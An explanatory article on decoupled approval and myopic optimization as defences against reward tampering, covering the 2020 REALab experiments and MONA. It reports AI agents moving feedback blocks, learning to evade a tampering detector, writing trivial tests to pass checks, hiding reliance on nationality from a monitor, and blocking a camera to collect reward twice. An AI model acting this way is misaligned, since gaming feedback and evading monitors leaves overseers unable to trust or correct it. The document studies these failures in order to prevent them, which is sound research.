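# Decoupled approval when the approver is a long simulated deliberation

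## How an agent is trained on approval, and what a deliberating approver is

Decoupled approval is a method of training artificial agents on judgments of their actions. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number as feedback, and adjusts its behavior so that higher numbers become more likely. An agent that can interfere with the source of its feedback can raise the number without doing the task. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) proves that the method removes the incentive to interfere under certain conditions, and tests it with a program that judges each action immediately. It is less clear what the method achieves when the judge deliberates at length, as a simulation of a person reflecting for years would.

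An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state of the world, it gives a probability for every action available there. Training changes the policy. In the ordinary case the feedback is a reward, which scores what has just happened, and the learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. It gets nothing at the moment it sacrifices its queen, and it learns that the sacrifice was good only because the formula passes credit for the win back to earlier moves.

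Approval is a rating of the action itself, with its long-run effects already taken into account. A strong chess player can rate a sacrifice highly as soon as it is made, because she sees the checkmate coming. Uesato and colleagues write δ(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s. They require only that δ rank actions as the supervisor does, so if she prefers a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂). The approver is whoever or whatever judges the action, and may be a person, a program or a simulated deliberation. The query is the action sent to the approver, and the verdict is the number that comes back. The executed action is the one the agent carries out in the world. It can differ from the query, and the 2020 method depends on sampling the two separately.

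Because each verdict already accounts for the long run, the learner doesn't need to add later verdicts to it. It can use myopic optimization, which trains each choice only on its own verdict. In the formula, this means setting γ to 0. *MONA* (2025), a later paper on the same combination, explains why the resulting agent need not behave short-sightedly. Myopic optimization leaves the value of future states out of the calculation, but the approver considers the future when it rates each choice.

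### Tampering

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), which describes a simulation platform for studying this fault, gives the example of an automated personal assistant. To make it useful, its designers ask the user how satisfied he is and train it to raise his rating. The assistant can raise the rating by doing good work, but also by getting the user addicted to games. His wishes then become easier to predict and satisfy, though he might never have agreed to this at the start.

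Tampering is changing the process that produces or carries the verdict instead of doing the intended task. The assistant does this by changing the user's preferences, which is less crude than overwriting a number in the computer's memory. The feedback form still works and the user answers it honestly, but his preferences are no longer the ones the designers had in mind. Identifying the problem requires a standard that the assistant cannot change. Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealized preferences from before any manipulation, and count the gap between those and his reported preferences as corruption of the feedback.

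Myopic optimization blocks some tampering by itself. If a user takes weeks to become dependent on games, the ratings they give a month later don't reward the agent for first offering a game. This protection fails when a single action is enough to tamper. Uesato and colleagues expect that agents in real use would choose among large actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, and one such instruction can start a long sequence of steps that ends in tampering.

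### Arthur and Hugh

The DeepMind group built on a proposal that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2014. He imagined a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. The proposal thus already included deliberation, but only hypothetically, since Hugh does not have to think about every action as long as Arthur can estimate the rating he would reach.

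Christiano expected such an agent to fail more gently than one that pursues a fixed goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, and Hugh can notice and correct the mistake, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that Arthur's ability is limited, because it acts only on what looks good to both of them. At chess, it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Letting Hugh think for longer is one way to raise that limit, although Christiano worried that very long reflection might also change what Hugh cares about.

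The size of the ratings matters as well as their order, because Hugh may know things that Arthur does not. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives onto the bridge, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid a detour. If Hugh instead gave a rating of, say, −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of crossing would fall to about −9, and Arthur would take the detour. An approver that has deliberated for years will often know more than the agent it judges, so its ratings would also have to reflect how much is at stake.

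In one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh occasionally enters a rating for some action at some moment, possibly a past one, whether or not Arthur took that action, and Arthur fits a model to these ratings. A reader objected that this agent looks like one that maximizes its next reward, and that it would learn to seize the terminal and give itself the highest rating. Christiano replied that an action can affect approval in two ways. First, the rating depends on which action is being judged. Second, carrying out the action may change how the judging is done, by altering Hugh or his terminal, which can also change the ratings of other actions. An agent that maximizes its next reward gains from both effects, whereas Arthur compares actions only by the first.

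He gave an example with numbers. Carrying out action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh, raised ratings or not, always puts action Y 0.1 above X. Let v be the rating that X would get from an unaffected Hugh. An agent that receives the rating of whatever it has just done gets v + 0.2 for doing X and v + 0.1 for doing Y, so it learns to do X. Arthur instead starts from one estimate p of the probability that it will carry out X, and asks how Hugh will rate each action given that estimate:

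expected rating of X = v + 0.2p

expected rating of Y = v + 0.1 + 0.2p

The difference is 0.1 in favor of Y for every value of p, so Arthur picks Y. Arthur may still expect the increase of 0.2, but it applies to both actions equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

That depends on X raising all ratings alike. Christiano conceded in the same exchange that if Arthur already put a high enough probability on hacking Hugh in a way that makes him rate hacking highly, Arthur might do it. The estimate would then be self-fulfilling. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the verdict on queries about that same action, and they acknowledge that such actions violate the main assumption behind their proofs.

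### Three forms of deliberating approver

A simulated deliberation is a computed process that represents what a person or group would conclude after thinking at length. It can be a mathematical definition that nobody runs, a running process cut off from the world ("sealed"), or a running process that can observe the world as it goes ("open"). The three forms differ in what the executed action can affect. This division and its two terms come from neither Christiano nor the DeepMind group.

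**A hypothetical that is never run.** Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a definition of this kind two years before he described Arthur and Hugh. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for saying what is good by describing how to find it out. Christiano's definition combines a mathematical model of one particular human brain, which it extracts from brain-imaging data, with a mathematical description of an idealized computer with unlimited power. The modeled person is given access to that computer, where he might build a pleasant workplace and a community of colleagues, and think for as long as the problem requires. The AI's goal is whatever answer he finally gives. *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short summary of the idea, warns that nobody would want to run an AI with these values and claims only that the definition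 is precise enough to criticize.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. An AI could still reason about the answer, as mathematicians do about such numbers.

The 2012 definition was meant to supply a goal for an AI, and Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the value of a whole possible world as how good the writer would judge it after idealized reflection. An approver has the smaller job of rating one action in one state. Christiano tentatively suggested in 2014 that precise definitions of "approval upon reflection" could do this job too.

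The agent cannot physically change what a fixed program would output, because that output is a mathematical fact. Readers who discussed the 2012 proposal added that the program should take no input from the AI. One of them pointed out that the AI could still influence the output, because the modeled person might think about the AI outside and let his expectations of its behavior shape his answer.

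For training, the larger difficulty is that a definition alone doesn't give the learner any numerical rewards. A person or machine has to estimate the verdict, and the agent's actions can affect that person or machine. A good estimate may also be impossible to get. One critic imagined replacing the brain-imaging data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which the data could be recovered only by exhaustive search. The definition would still pick out the same answer, but an AI with only the definition could no longer work out even that torture is bad according to that answer.

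**A sealed deliberation.** Here the process does run, but its designers fix every input before the executed action takes effect. The inputs are the query and the starting record, a description of the world and the deliberators from which the deliberation begins. Suppose that at noon the personal assistant's designers save a record of the user and his affairs, together with the query "recommend this game". At one minute past noon, the assistant carries out a separately chosen action. For the next week, simulated copies of the user think about the query, working from the noon record, which contains no trace of what the assistant did afterwards. This closely matches the formal definition of 2020, in which the true verdict depends only on the query and the state before the executed action.

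The seal protects only the deliberation's inputs. The executed action could still damage the computer running the deliberation or alter the verdict on its way back, and the assistant's actions before noon have already helped shape the record. The query itself can also do harm. One reader of the 2014 proposal imagined a simulated Hugh in a box with a description of a possible action and a dial for his approval, and predicted that a search over actions would find a description that brainwashes him into turning the dial up. Another reader replied that this danger comes from asking Hugh to approve long sequences of actions as a whole, and that single small actions leave much less room for it.

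An **open deliberation** can consult the world while it runs. The deliberators might look up a price, ask the real user a question, or wait to see what the executed action led to. A living person who takes a week to reply is an open approver whether or not anyone intends it, since she spends that week in the world that the action has changed. Openness is useful because the noon record may lack a fact that the verdict depends on, and more thought can't supply it. But the executed action may have altered any fact the deliberators look up. If they ask the user on Thursday whether he enjoys the games, the assistant may already have got him hooked on them on Monday. Similarly, *MONA* keeps real-world feedback out of its approval because that feedback would bring back reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by means its designers did not intend.

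The 2020 guarantees come from a simpler setting than any of these. Uesato and colleagues assume that the approver knows the environment well enough to give accurate verdicts. In their formal model, each verdict also arrives at the next step, although they describe the approver as free to evaluate queries in its own time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to relax the accuracy assumption by replacing an exact approval signal with two learned models, which predict the probability of intended behavior and the probability of hacking. A long deliberation puts both assumptions in doubt, because its verdict may be wrong even after years of thought and may arrive after the agent has taken thousands of further actions. This leaves open which of the guarantees need an approver that is accurate and answers immediately.

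## How decoupled approval works

An action cannot corrupt its own rating if the rating comes first. Uesato and colleagues introduce their method with a simpler procedure based on this idea, which they call human-in-the-loop approval. At each step, the agent describes its proposed action to a human supervisor, who rates it before the agent acts. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a personal assistant that writes its user's satisfaction ratings to a file and learns from the file. If the assistant proposes to fill the file with top marks, the user rates that proposal while the file is still intact. The assistant may then do it anyway, but the learning algorithm already has an uncorrupted rating of the action.

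Uesato and colleagues call this procedure impractical. The agent has to wait for a rating before every action, and most of the agents in their experiments trained for roughly 100 million steps. At one second per rating, such an agent would wait more than three years. If the supervisor deliberated for a week over each proposal, the agent would wait about two million years.

Decoupled approval lets the agent act without waiting for the approver's verdict. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and submits the other to the approver as the query. Training uses only the verdict on the query. The executed action may tamper with the feedback before that verdict comes back, but because the two draws are independent, a query about tampering is no more likely than any other query to coincide with actual tampering.

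Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced the method on the forum LessWrong, describing it as closely related to Christiano's approval-directed agents and to counterfactual oracles, a 2017 design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke for systems that answer questions. A counterfactual oracle never trains on an answer that its supervisor has seen, so it can't be rewarded for an answer's effect on the reader.

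### The corrupt feedback MDP

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities p₀ of starting in each state, a transition function f that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function r that describes the intended task, and a discount factor γ. A learner in an ordinary MDP always receives the true reward, so the model rules out tampering by assumption.

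The corrupt feedback MDP removes that assumption. It adds a set K of possible queries, a set D of possible verdicts and a corruption function c, which makes the full model (S, A, D, K, p₀, f, r, γ, c). In decoupled approval the queries are actions and the verdicts are numbers. One step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The agent executes action a and submits query k.
3. The approver's true verdict on the query is δ(s, k).
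4. The executed action takes the world to a new state s′, with the probabilities that f gives for s and a.
5. The agent receives the verdict c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), which may differ from the true one.

The true verdict depends on the state before the executed action, and the corruption depends on the state after it, s′. The executed action can therefore affect the received verdict only through s′. For the personal assistant, s′ includes the user's state of mind and his sources of information.

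Kumar and colleagues leave δ out of the model because the agent's designer chooses it, whereas c is a fact about the world that the designer has to accept. The reward r is used only to evaluate the finished agent, which never observes r directly.

No learning method can cope with every possible c. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this for rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using an earlier model that the corrupt feedback MDP extends. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world where a state truly worth r is worth 1 − r, and where the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards as in the first. The agent must then behave the same way in both worlds, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible total reward is therefore at least half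 that of the worst policy.

In one of their examples, a house robot receives the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. It could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one, and the robot can't tell which is corrupt without further information. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in this setting and gives them that information as a single verified record of the reward channel.

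Everitt and colleagues traced part of the problem to how an ordinary agent learns a state's reward, which is only by being in that state. If the state inflates its own reward, no other observation contradicts it. They proposed decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can also observe the reward of another. Suppose at most one of two states corrupts observations, and the agent observes from both that the first state is worth 0 and the second 1. At least one state gives correct observations, and the two agree, so both are correct. An ordinary agent would observe each state's reward only from that state, and could rule out only one of the four possible reward functions. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among observations of a state's reward from more than 2q different states gives the true reward.

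Corruption must still be limited when feedback is decoupled. Everitt and colleagues point out that their impossibility result also holds for decoupled feedback, because an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state corrupts observations in the same way.

The 2020 method uses decoupling differently. Its queries concern the state the agent is currently in, which concentrates the feedback on situations the agent actually meets. It also makes no attempt to find out which states are corrupt, and relies on the corruption canceling out. For this, Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

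c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

Here d is the true verdict and c(s′) is a fixed number for each state. An example is a button that adds ten points to whatever verdict comes next. The agent's behavior determines whether the points are added, but the amount is the same for every query.

### An example with two actions

The appendix to the 2020 paper describes a world with two actions, x0 and x1. Executing either action takes the world to a state of the same name. In both states, the approver gives action x0 a verdict of 1 and action x1 a verdict of 0. State x1 adds 10 to any verdict, and state x0 adds nothing.

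In ordinary approval training, the agent asks about the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for x0 and 0 + 10 = 10 for x1, so it learns to choose x1. Myopic optimization doesn't help, because the corruption affects the approval given to the action that caused it.

Ordinary approval training can favor tampering even when tampering doesn't always succeed. Uesato and colleagues show that it does so whenever the amount corruption adds to approval exceeds the loss in true approval divided by the increase in the chance of reaching the corrupting state. If tampering lowers true approval by 1 point and makes the corrupting state one percentage point more likely, any added amount above 100 is enough.

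Now suppose that the agent executes x1 with probability p and draws its query separately. There are four possible combinations:

| | x0 executed (probability 1 − p) | x1 executed (probability p) | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query x0** | 1 | 11 | 1 + 10p |
| **Query x1** | 0 | 10 | 10p |

The average verdict on x0 is 1 higher than the average verdict on x1, whatever the value of p. For example, if the agent executes x1 nine times in ten, the averages are 10 and 9. Ordinary approval training observes only two of the four cells, the 1 at the top left and the 10 at the bottom right, so it compares a verdict without the bonus to a verdict with it. In Christiano's example of Arthur, an expected rise of 0.2p applies to both actions and cancels in the same way, but Arthur has to predict the rise, whereas the learner here needs no model of tampering.

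### The policy-gradient algorithm

The first of the two published algorithms modifies policy gradients, a standard family of learning methods. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and π(k | s) is the probability it gives to action k in state s. The algorithm, which the paper abbreviates as DA-PG, has these lines:

1. Set the parameters to their starting values.
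2. Repeat the following lines for each time step.
3. Observe the current state s.
4. Draw an executed action a from the policy, and draw a query k from the same policy, independently.
5. Carry out a, which leads to the next state s′, and receive the verdict d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
6. Change the parameters from θ to θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

In line 6, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Moving the parameters in the direction of the score, ∇ log π(k | s), makes k more likely. The score is multiplied by the verdict, so a large positive verdict moves the policy strongly toward k and a negative one moves it away. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The executed action can affect line 6 only through d̃.

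The algorithm differs from an ordinary approval-trained policy gradient only in line 4, where k is drawn separately from a. Setting k equal to a there gives the ordinary algorithm.

Proposition 7 of the paper states that under additive, query-independent corruption, the average update is the same as it would be if there were no corruption at all:

E[c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

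E is the average over everything random in the step, with the state s and the parameters θ held fixed. The right-hand side is the average update an ordinary approval-trained agent would receive if every verdict reached it uncorrupted.

The proof begins by replacing the received verdict with δ(s, k) + c(s′), which the assumption about corruption allows. The left-hand side then splits into two averages:

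E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)]

The second average contains all the corruption, and the proof has to show that it is zero. This is where independence comes in. The state s′ depends on the executed action a and on chance events in the world, but not on k, which the agent drew separately. The average of a product of two independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

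E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The average score is always zero. To see this, note that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Averaging the score means weighting it by π(k | s), which cancels the division:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions k. The actions' probabilities add up to 1 for any θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The corruption term is therefore E[c(s′)] × 0 = 0, however large the corruption is. Intuitively, a policy can't make every action more likely at once, so a bonus that applies equally to all queries doesn't push it in any direction on average.

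The remaining term is E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)]. Since k and a come from the same policy, replacing k with a doesn't change the average, which gives the right-hand side of the proposition.

If the query were the executed action, s′ would depend on it, and the average of the product would no longer equal the product of the averages. Large bonuses would then multiply the scores of actions that lead to corrupting states. Separate draws would not help either if c(s′) also depended on k, because the corruption would vary with the score it multiplies.

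The proof holds however the approver arrives at δ(s, k), as long as the verdict depends only on s and k and is available when line 6 uses it. The approver could read the verdict from a table of numbers or reach it through a simulated century of argument. Uesato and colleagues do not discuss simulated deliberations of this kind, but this result follows directly from their definitions.

### From one update to a trained policy

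Proposition 7 concerns the average of a single update. The two-action example shows how far individual updates can stray from it. The calculations in this and the next two paragraphs are not in the paper, though they use only its algorithm and its example. Let the policy have one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) as the probability of x1. The score is then 1 − p for x1 and −p for x0. Leaving out the learning rate, the average updates are

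decoupled: p(1 − p) × 10p − p(1 − p) × (1 + 10p) = −p(1 − p)

ordinary: p(1 − p) × 10 − p(1 − p) × 1 = 9p(1 − p)

Decoupled training lowers the probability of x1 at every value of p between 0 and 1, while ordinary approval training raises it nine times as fast.

When p is one half, however, the four combinations of executed action and query produce updates of −0.5, 0, −5.5 and +5, each with the same probability. Their average is −0.25. The +5 update, which occurs when the agent executes x1 and asks about it on the same step, reinforces tampering, and only the equally likely −5.5 update offsets it. The standard deviation is about 3.7, or 15 times the size of the average. If p stayed at one half, it would take about 220 updates for the drift away from x1 to become as large as the accumulated noise, compared with a single update without corruption.

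Subtracting the average verdict before each update is a common way to reduce such noise, but here it lowers the figure only to 100, because the noise comes from the executed action, which the subtraction cannot account for. This matters little when a program supplies millions of verdicts an hour, but it matters more when each verdict comes from a long deliberation.

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two desirable properties of such an algorithm. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state, moving the parameters to their average next value does not lower the expected approval. It has aligned convergence incentives if the policy eventually settles on one with the highest approval. They prove the update property for a policy that mixes two fixed policies in adjustable proportions. The average change in the mixing parameter is a positive number times the difference between the two policies'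 expected approval, so on average the mixture shifts toward the one with higher expected approval. The two-action policy above is a simple case, which mixes always choosing x0 with always choosing x1.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. DA-PG's average update matches that of an uncorrupted policy gradient, so the known result that the gradient shrinks to zero under certain conditions also applies to DA-PG. But the policy may not be the best one when the gradient reaches zero. Convergence to the best policy follows only if expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, which means it has no lower peaks to get stuck on. This generally isn't true of neural networks. Policy gradients have the same limitation even without tampering.

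### The Q-learning version

The second algorithm, DA-QL, modifies Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, k), one for each action in each state, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each verdict, it moves the estimate for the query toward the received value:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

As in DA-PG, the agent draws the executed action and the query independently. It also divides the learning rate α by the probability of the query, so a rare query changes its estimate proportionally more. Without this correction, called importance weighting, the algorithm can converge on the tampering action even in the two-action example.

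Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction and finitely many states and actions, the differences between estimates become accurate. For any two queries k and k′ in state s, Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) converges with probability 1 to δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′). The individual estimates may still be too high, since the average corruption raises them all equally, but the agent chooses by their order, which is correct. In the example, the estimate for x0 ends up exactly 1 above the estimate for x1.

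DA-QL also explores at different rates in the two draws. The chance of executing an action at random falls toward zero as the agent revisits a state, but the chance of asking about any given action never falls below a fixed minimum. The agent can therefore keep collecting verdicts about an action long after it has almost stopped executing that action.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering without adding a penalty. In the two-action example, the policy abandons x1 because its true approval is lower, and would do so just as fast if state x1 added nothing. If the approver gave both actions a verdict of 1, the average update would be zero, and nothing would discourage the agent from executing x1. Uesato and colleagues call an approver tampering-agnostic if its verdicts contain no information about which actions corrupt the feedback. For such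 approvers, they guarantee only that the agent won't pursue corruption for its own sake.

Decoupled approval makes the approver's job easier. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, pointed out in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the method that a user who hears a proposal to rewrite the ratings file only has to notice that rewriting it doesn't help him, not that it would corrupt the training. A detector that penalizes tampering has a harder task, because the agent gains from any tampering it misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest using both, so that the penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches and decoupling removes the reward for the rest.

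Shah's main reservation is that decoupling doesn't prevent irreversible damage. Current agents learn mostly from experience, so an agent may try tampering at random before it has learned anything about tampering. Decoupling ensures that training doesn't reinforce the attempt. That is enough if each attempt does little harm or if the environment resets after each episode, as it did in the 2020 experiments, but not if an attempt permanently rewrites the program that computes the feedback. Shah thought that a more advanced system, which reasons about actions before trying them, might never tamper once the incentive was gone.

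The guarantee also depends on the form of the corruption. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about this form too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker one would be enough if the policy rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to later work. *MONA* likewise describes decoupled approval as similar to its own method but dependent on stronger assumptions.

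Finally, the true verdict has to be right. Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent as the supervisor gave it, from accurate feedback, which reflects what the supervisor really wants. The corrupt feedback MDP assumes that feedback is accurate but not that it is secure. It also assumes that the approver receives the current state and the query intact, since c changes only the verdict. Proposition 7 shows that the agent learns, on average, as if it had received δ directly, including any mistakes in δ. If the approver prefers the worse of two actions, decoupled training will teach the agent to prefer it too.

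Decoupling can make accurate verdicts harder to give, because the approver often has to judge an action the agent did not take and imagine what would have followed. Larger differences between verdicts produce larger updates, so an approver who gives nearly the same verdict to every option in an unimportant choice lets the important choices have more influence on training.

One possible remedy is to put more effort into each verdict. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification, in which the agent helps the supervisor judge, and debate, which structures the task to make judging easier. *MONA* suggests that prediction markets or entire research projects could supply approval during training, even if they take far too long to use in real time. But it also warns that an agent trained on approval still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. In the corrupt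 feedback MDP, an approver who is misled by a proposal gives an inaccurate δ(s, k), and decoupling does not correct that error before it reaches the policy.

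## What experiments have found

The proofs concern average updates and small tables of estimates. Uesato and colleagues tested whether decoupled approval also works with neural networks by training agents in REALab, a simulated 3D world where agents can move objects to tamper with their feedback.

### Apples and movable blocks

Most simulators pass feedback to the learner through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab instead stores each number in a register, which in these experiments is a pair of blocks in the same world as the agent. The number is the difference between the two blocks' positions along one axis. Kumar and colleagues explain that the simulator writes a new number by moving one block, the offset block, to the right distance from where the other, the base block, originally stood. If the agent pushes the offset block, it corrupts only the current number,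 because the next write repositions that block. If it pushes the base block ten units along the axis, every later number is off by ten, much as with the button that adds ten points to any verdict.

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The agent doesn't need to touch the blocks to complete the task.

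Uesato and colleagues first trained one agent on true rewards, sent through a secure channel, until its neural network could estimate how much reward would follow from each action. They then used that network as the approver for the other agents' queries. The approval for an action was the network's estimate for that action minus its average estimate over all actions. Moving a block therefore lowered an action's approval only if it also meant collecting fewer apples.

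An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return was the true reward collected in an episode, regardless of what the blocks showed.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
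| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent spent its episodes moving blocks and collected almost no apples. The agent with secure feedback gained nothing from moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably how often an agent knocks into them while gathering apples. DA-PG tampered no more often than that. DA-QL tampered twice as often, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that its importance weighting may work less well with a neural network than with a table. When they removed the weighting, DA-QL's rate rose to 19%.

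### How much came from decoupling

Ordinary approval training, without decoupling, accounted for most of the reduction in tampering, lowering it from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and 18% with policy gradients. These agents gathered apples until their route took them near a register, threw a block to raise the next verdict, then resumed gathering. They didn't seek out blocks because myopic optimization did not reward them for later verdicts.

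Decoupling removed most of the remaining excess tampering. With policy gradients, it cut tampering by 12 percentage points, which was all of the excess over the secure agent. With Q-learning, it cut 14 points out of an excess of 20. This comparison isolates the effect of decoupling, because the ordinary and decoupled agents differ only in where the query comes from. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Besides being myopic, the approval agents learned from a network trained on true rewards, so some of the drop from 78% may come from better feedback. The policy-gradient agents also used a different learning algorithm.

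How much decoupling reduces tampering also depends on the approver. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, agents collect good objects and avoid bad ones. Uesato and colleagues trained the approver network for this task with a penalty for tampering. Standard agents tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3%. With policy gradients, the rate was 1% with or without decoupling, so decoupling did not reduce it further. When the approver did not account for tampering, the agent it came from often moved blocks on this task, and so did agents trained on its approval.

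Decoupled approval did best where the proofs' assumptions held. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger in scale than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the approver's return. DA-PG succeeded in every world, while ordinary approval training with policy gradients succeeded in 35% of them.

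Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab breaks the assumption that corruption is the same for every query. One possible reason is that the query is also sent to the approver through a register, so a disturbed block could make the approver judge the wrong action. The low tampering rates in Unlock Door are some evidence that decoupling still works when the assumption is violated, but the experiment didn't measure how large the violations were.

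Whether even a constant error does harm depends on the kind of feedback. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator, giving the learner each demonstrated action as a whole number. With secure feedback these agents did well, with an average return of 14.0. When the number went through the blocks, the return fell by about half for one imitation method and three quarters for the other. A displaced base block adds the same amount to every verdict, so their order stays the same. But adding that amount to the number of a demonstrated action gives the number of a different action, which the agent then learns to copy.

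### The detector that the agent learned to evade

Uesato and colleagues also tried detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a neural network on labeled examples of agents that tampered and agents that didn't. They then subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability passed 0.5.

The detector looked good before anyone trained an agent against it. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had played no part in the detector's training. It also cut the tampering rate of the agent with secure feedback from 6% to 2% with hardly any loss of return, and it never ended one of that agent's episodes early.

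Agents that learned from the blocks found a way around the detector. They ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, slightly more than standard agents without a detector, and had an average return of only 1.2. In 46% of episodes they tampered without setting off the detector's cutoff. A standard agent moved one block to its target position, while the agent trained against the detector spun between the two blocks and nudged each a little at a time.

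The detector had a perfect record on agents that had no incentive to evade it. Once avoiding detection increased their reward, training pushed agents toward tampering that the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues point out that designers could instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished agent.

### Weaknesses of the 2020 evidence

The reported figures are averages over only two training runs per method, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except for standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The 12- and 14-point effects of decoupling are much larger than 3 points, but the gap between standard and approval training is less precise than it appears in the table. The evidence that decoupling helps in a 3D world also comes from a single task, since decoupling made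 little difference to tampering in Seek-Avoid.

The approver is a larger weakness of the experiment as evidence about deliberation. It had learned from the true rewards, which a real designer lacks, and it judged a query at each of roughly 100 million steps without delay. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn from decoupled verdicts when they are accurate, instant and require almost no computation, but a deliberating approver's verdicts might meet none of these conditions.

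### MONA: the same horizon test with language models

*MONA*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, gives a cleaner test of myopic optimization. Its method, also called MONA, trains each action on approval plus the action's immediate reward. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that use language models, both methods received the same rewards at each step, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited earlier actions for later rewards.

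In the first environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rates the tests for correctness, but not for whether they cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did better on independent tests that neither agent had seen.

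The second environment concerns loan applications. A model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

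0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored above this limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, who are always rejected in the data, more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

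The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. According to data released with the paper and reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. In a further test, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behavior. The test matters because an agent might avoid tampering only because it never tried it.

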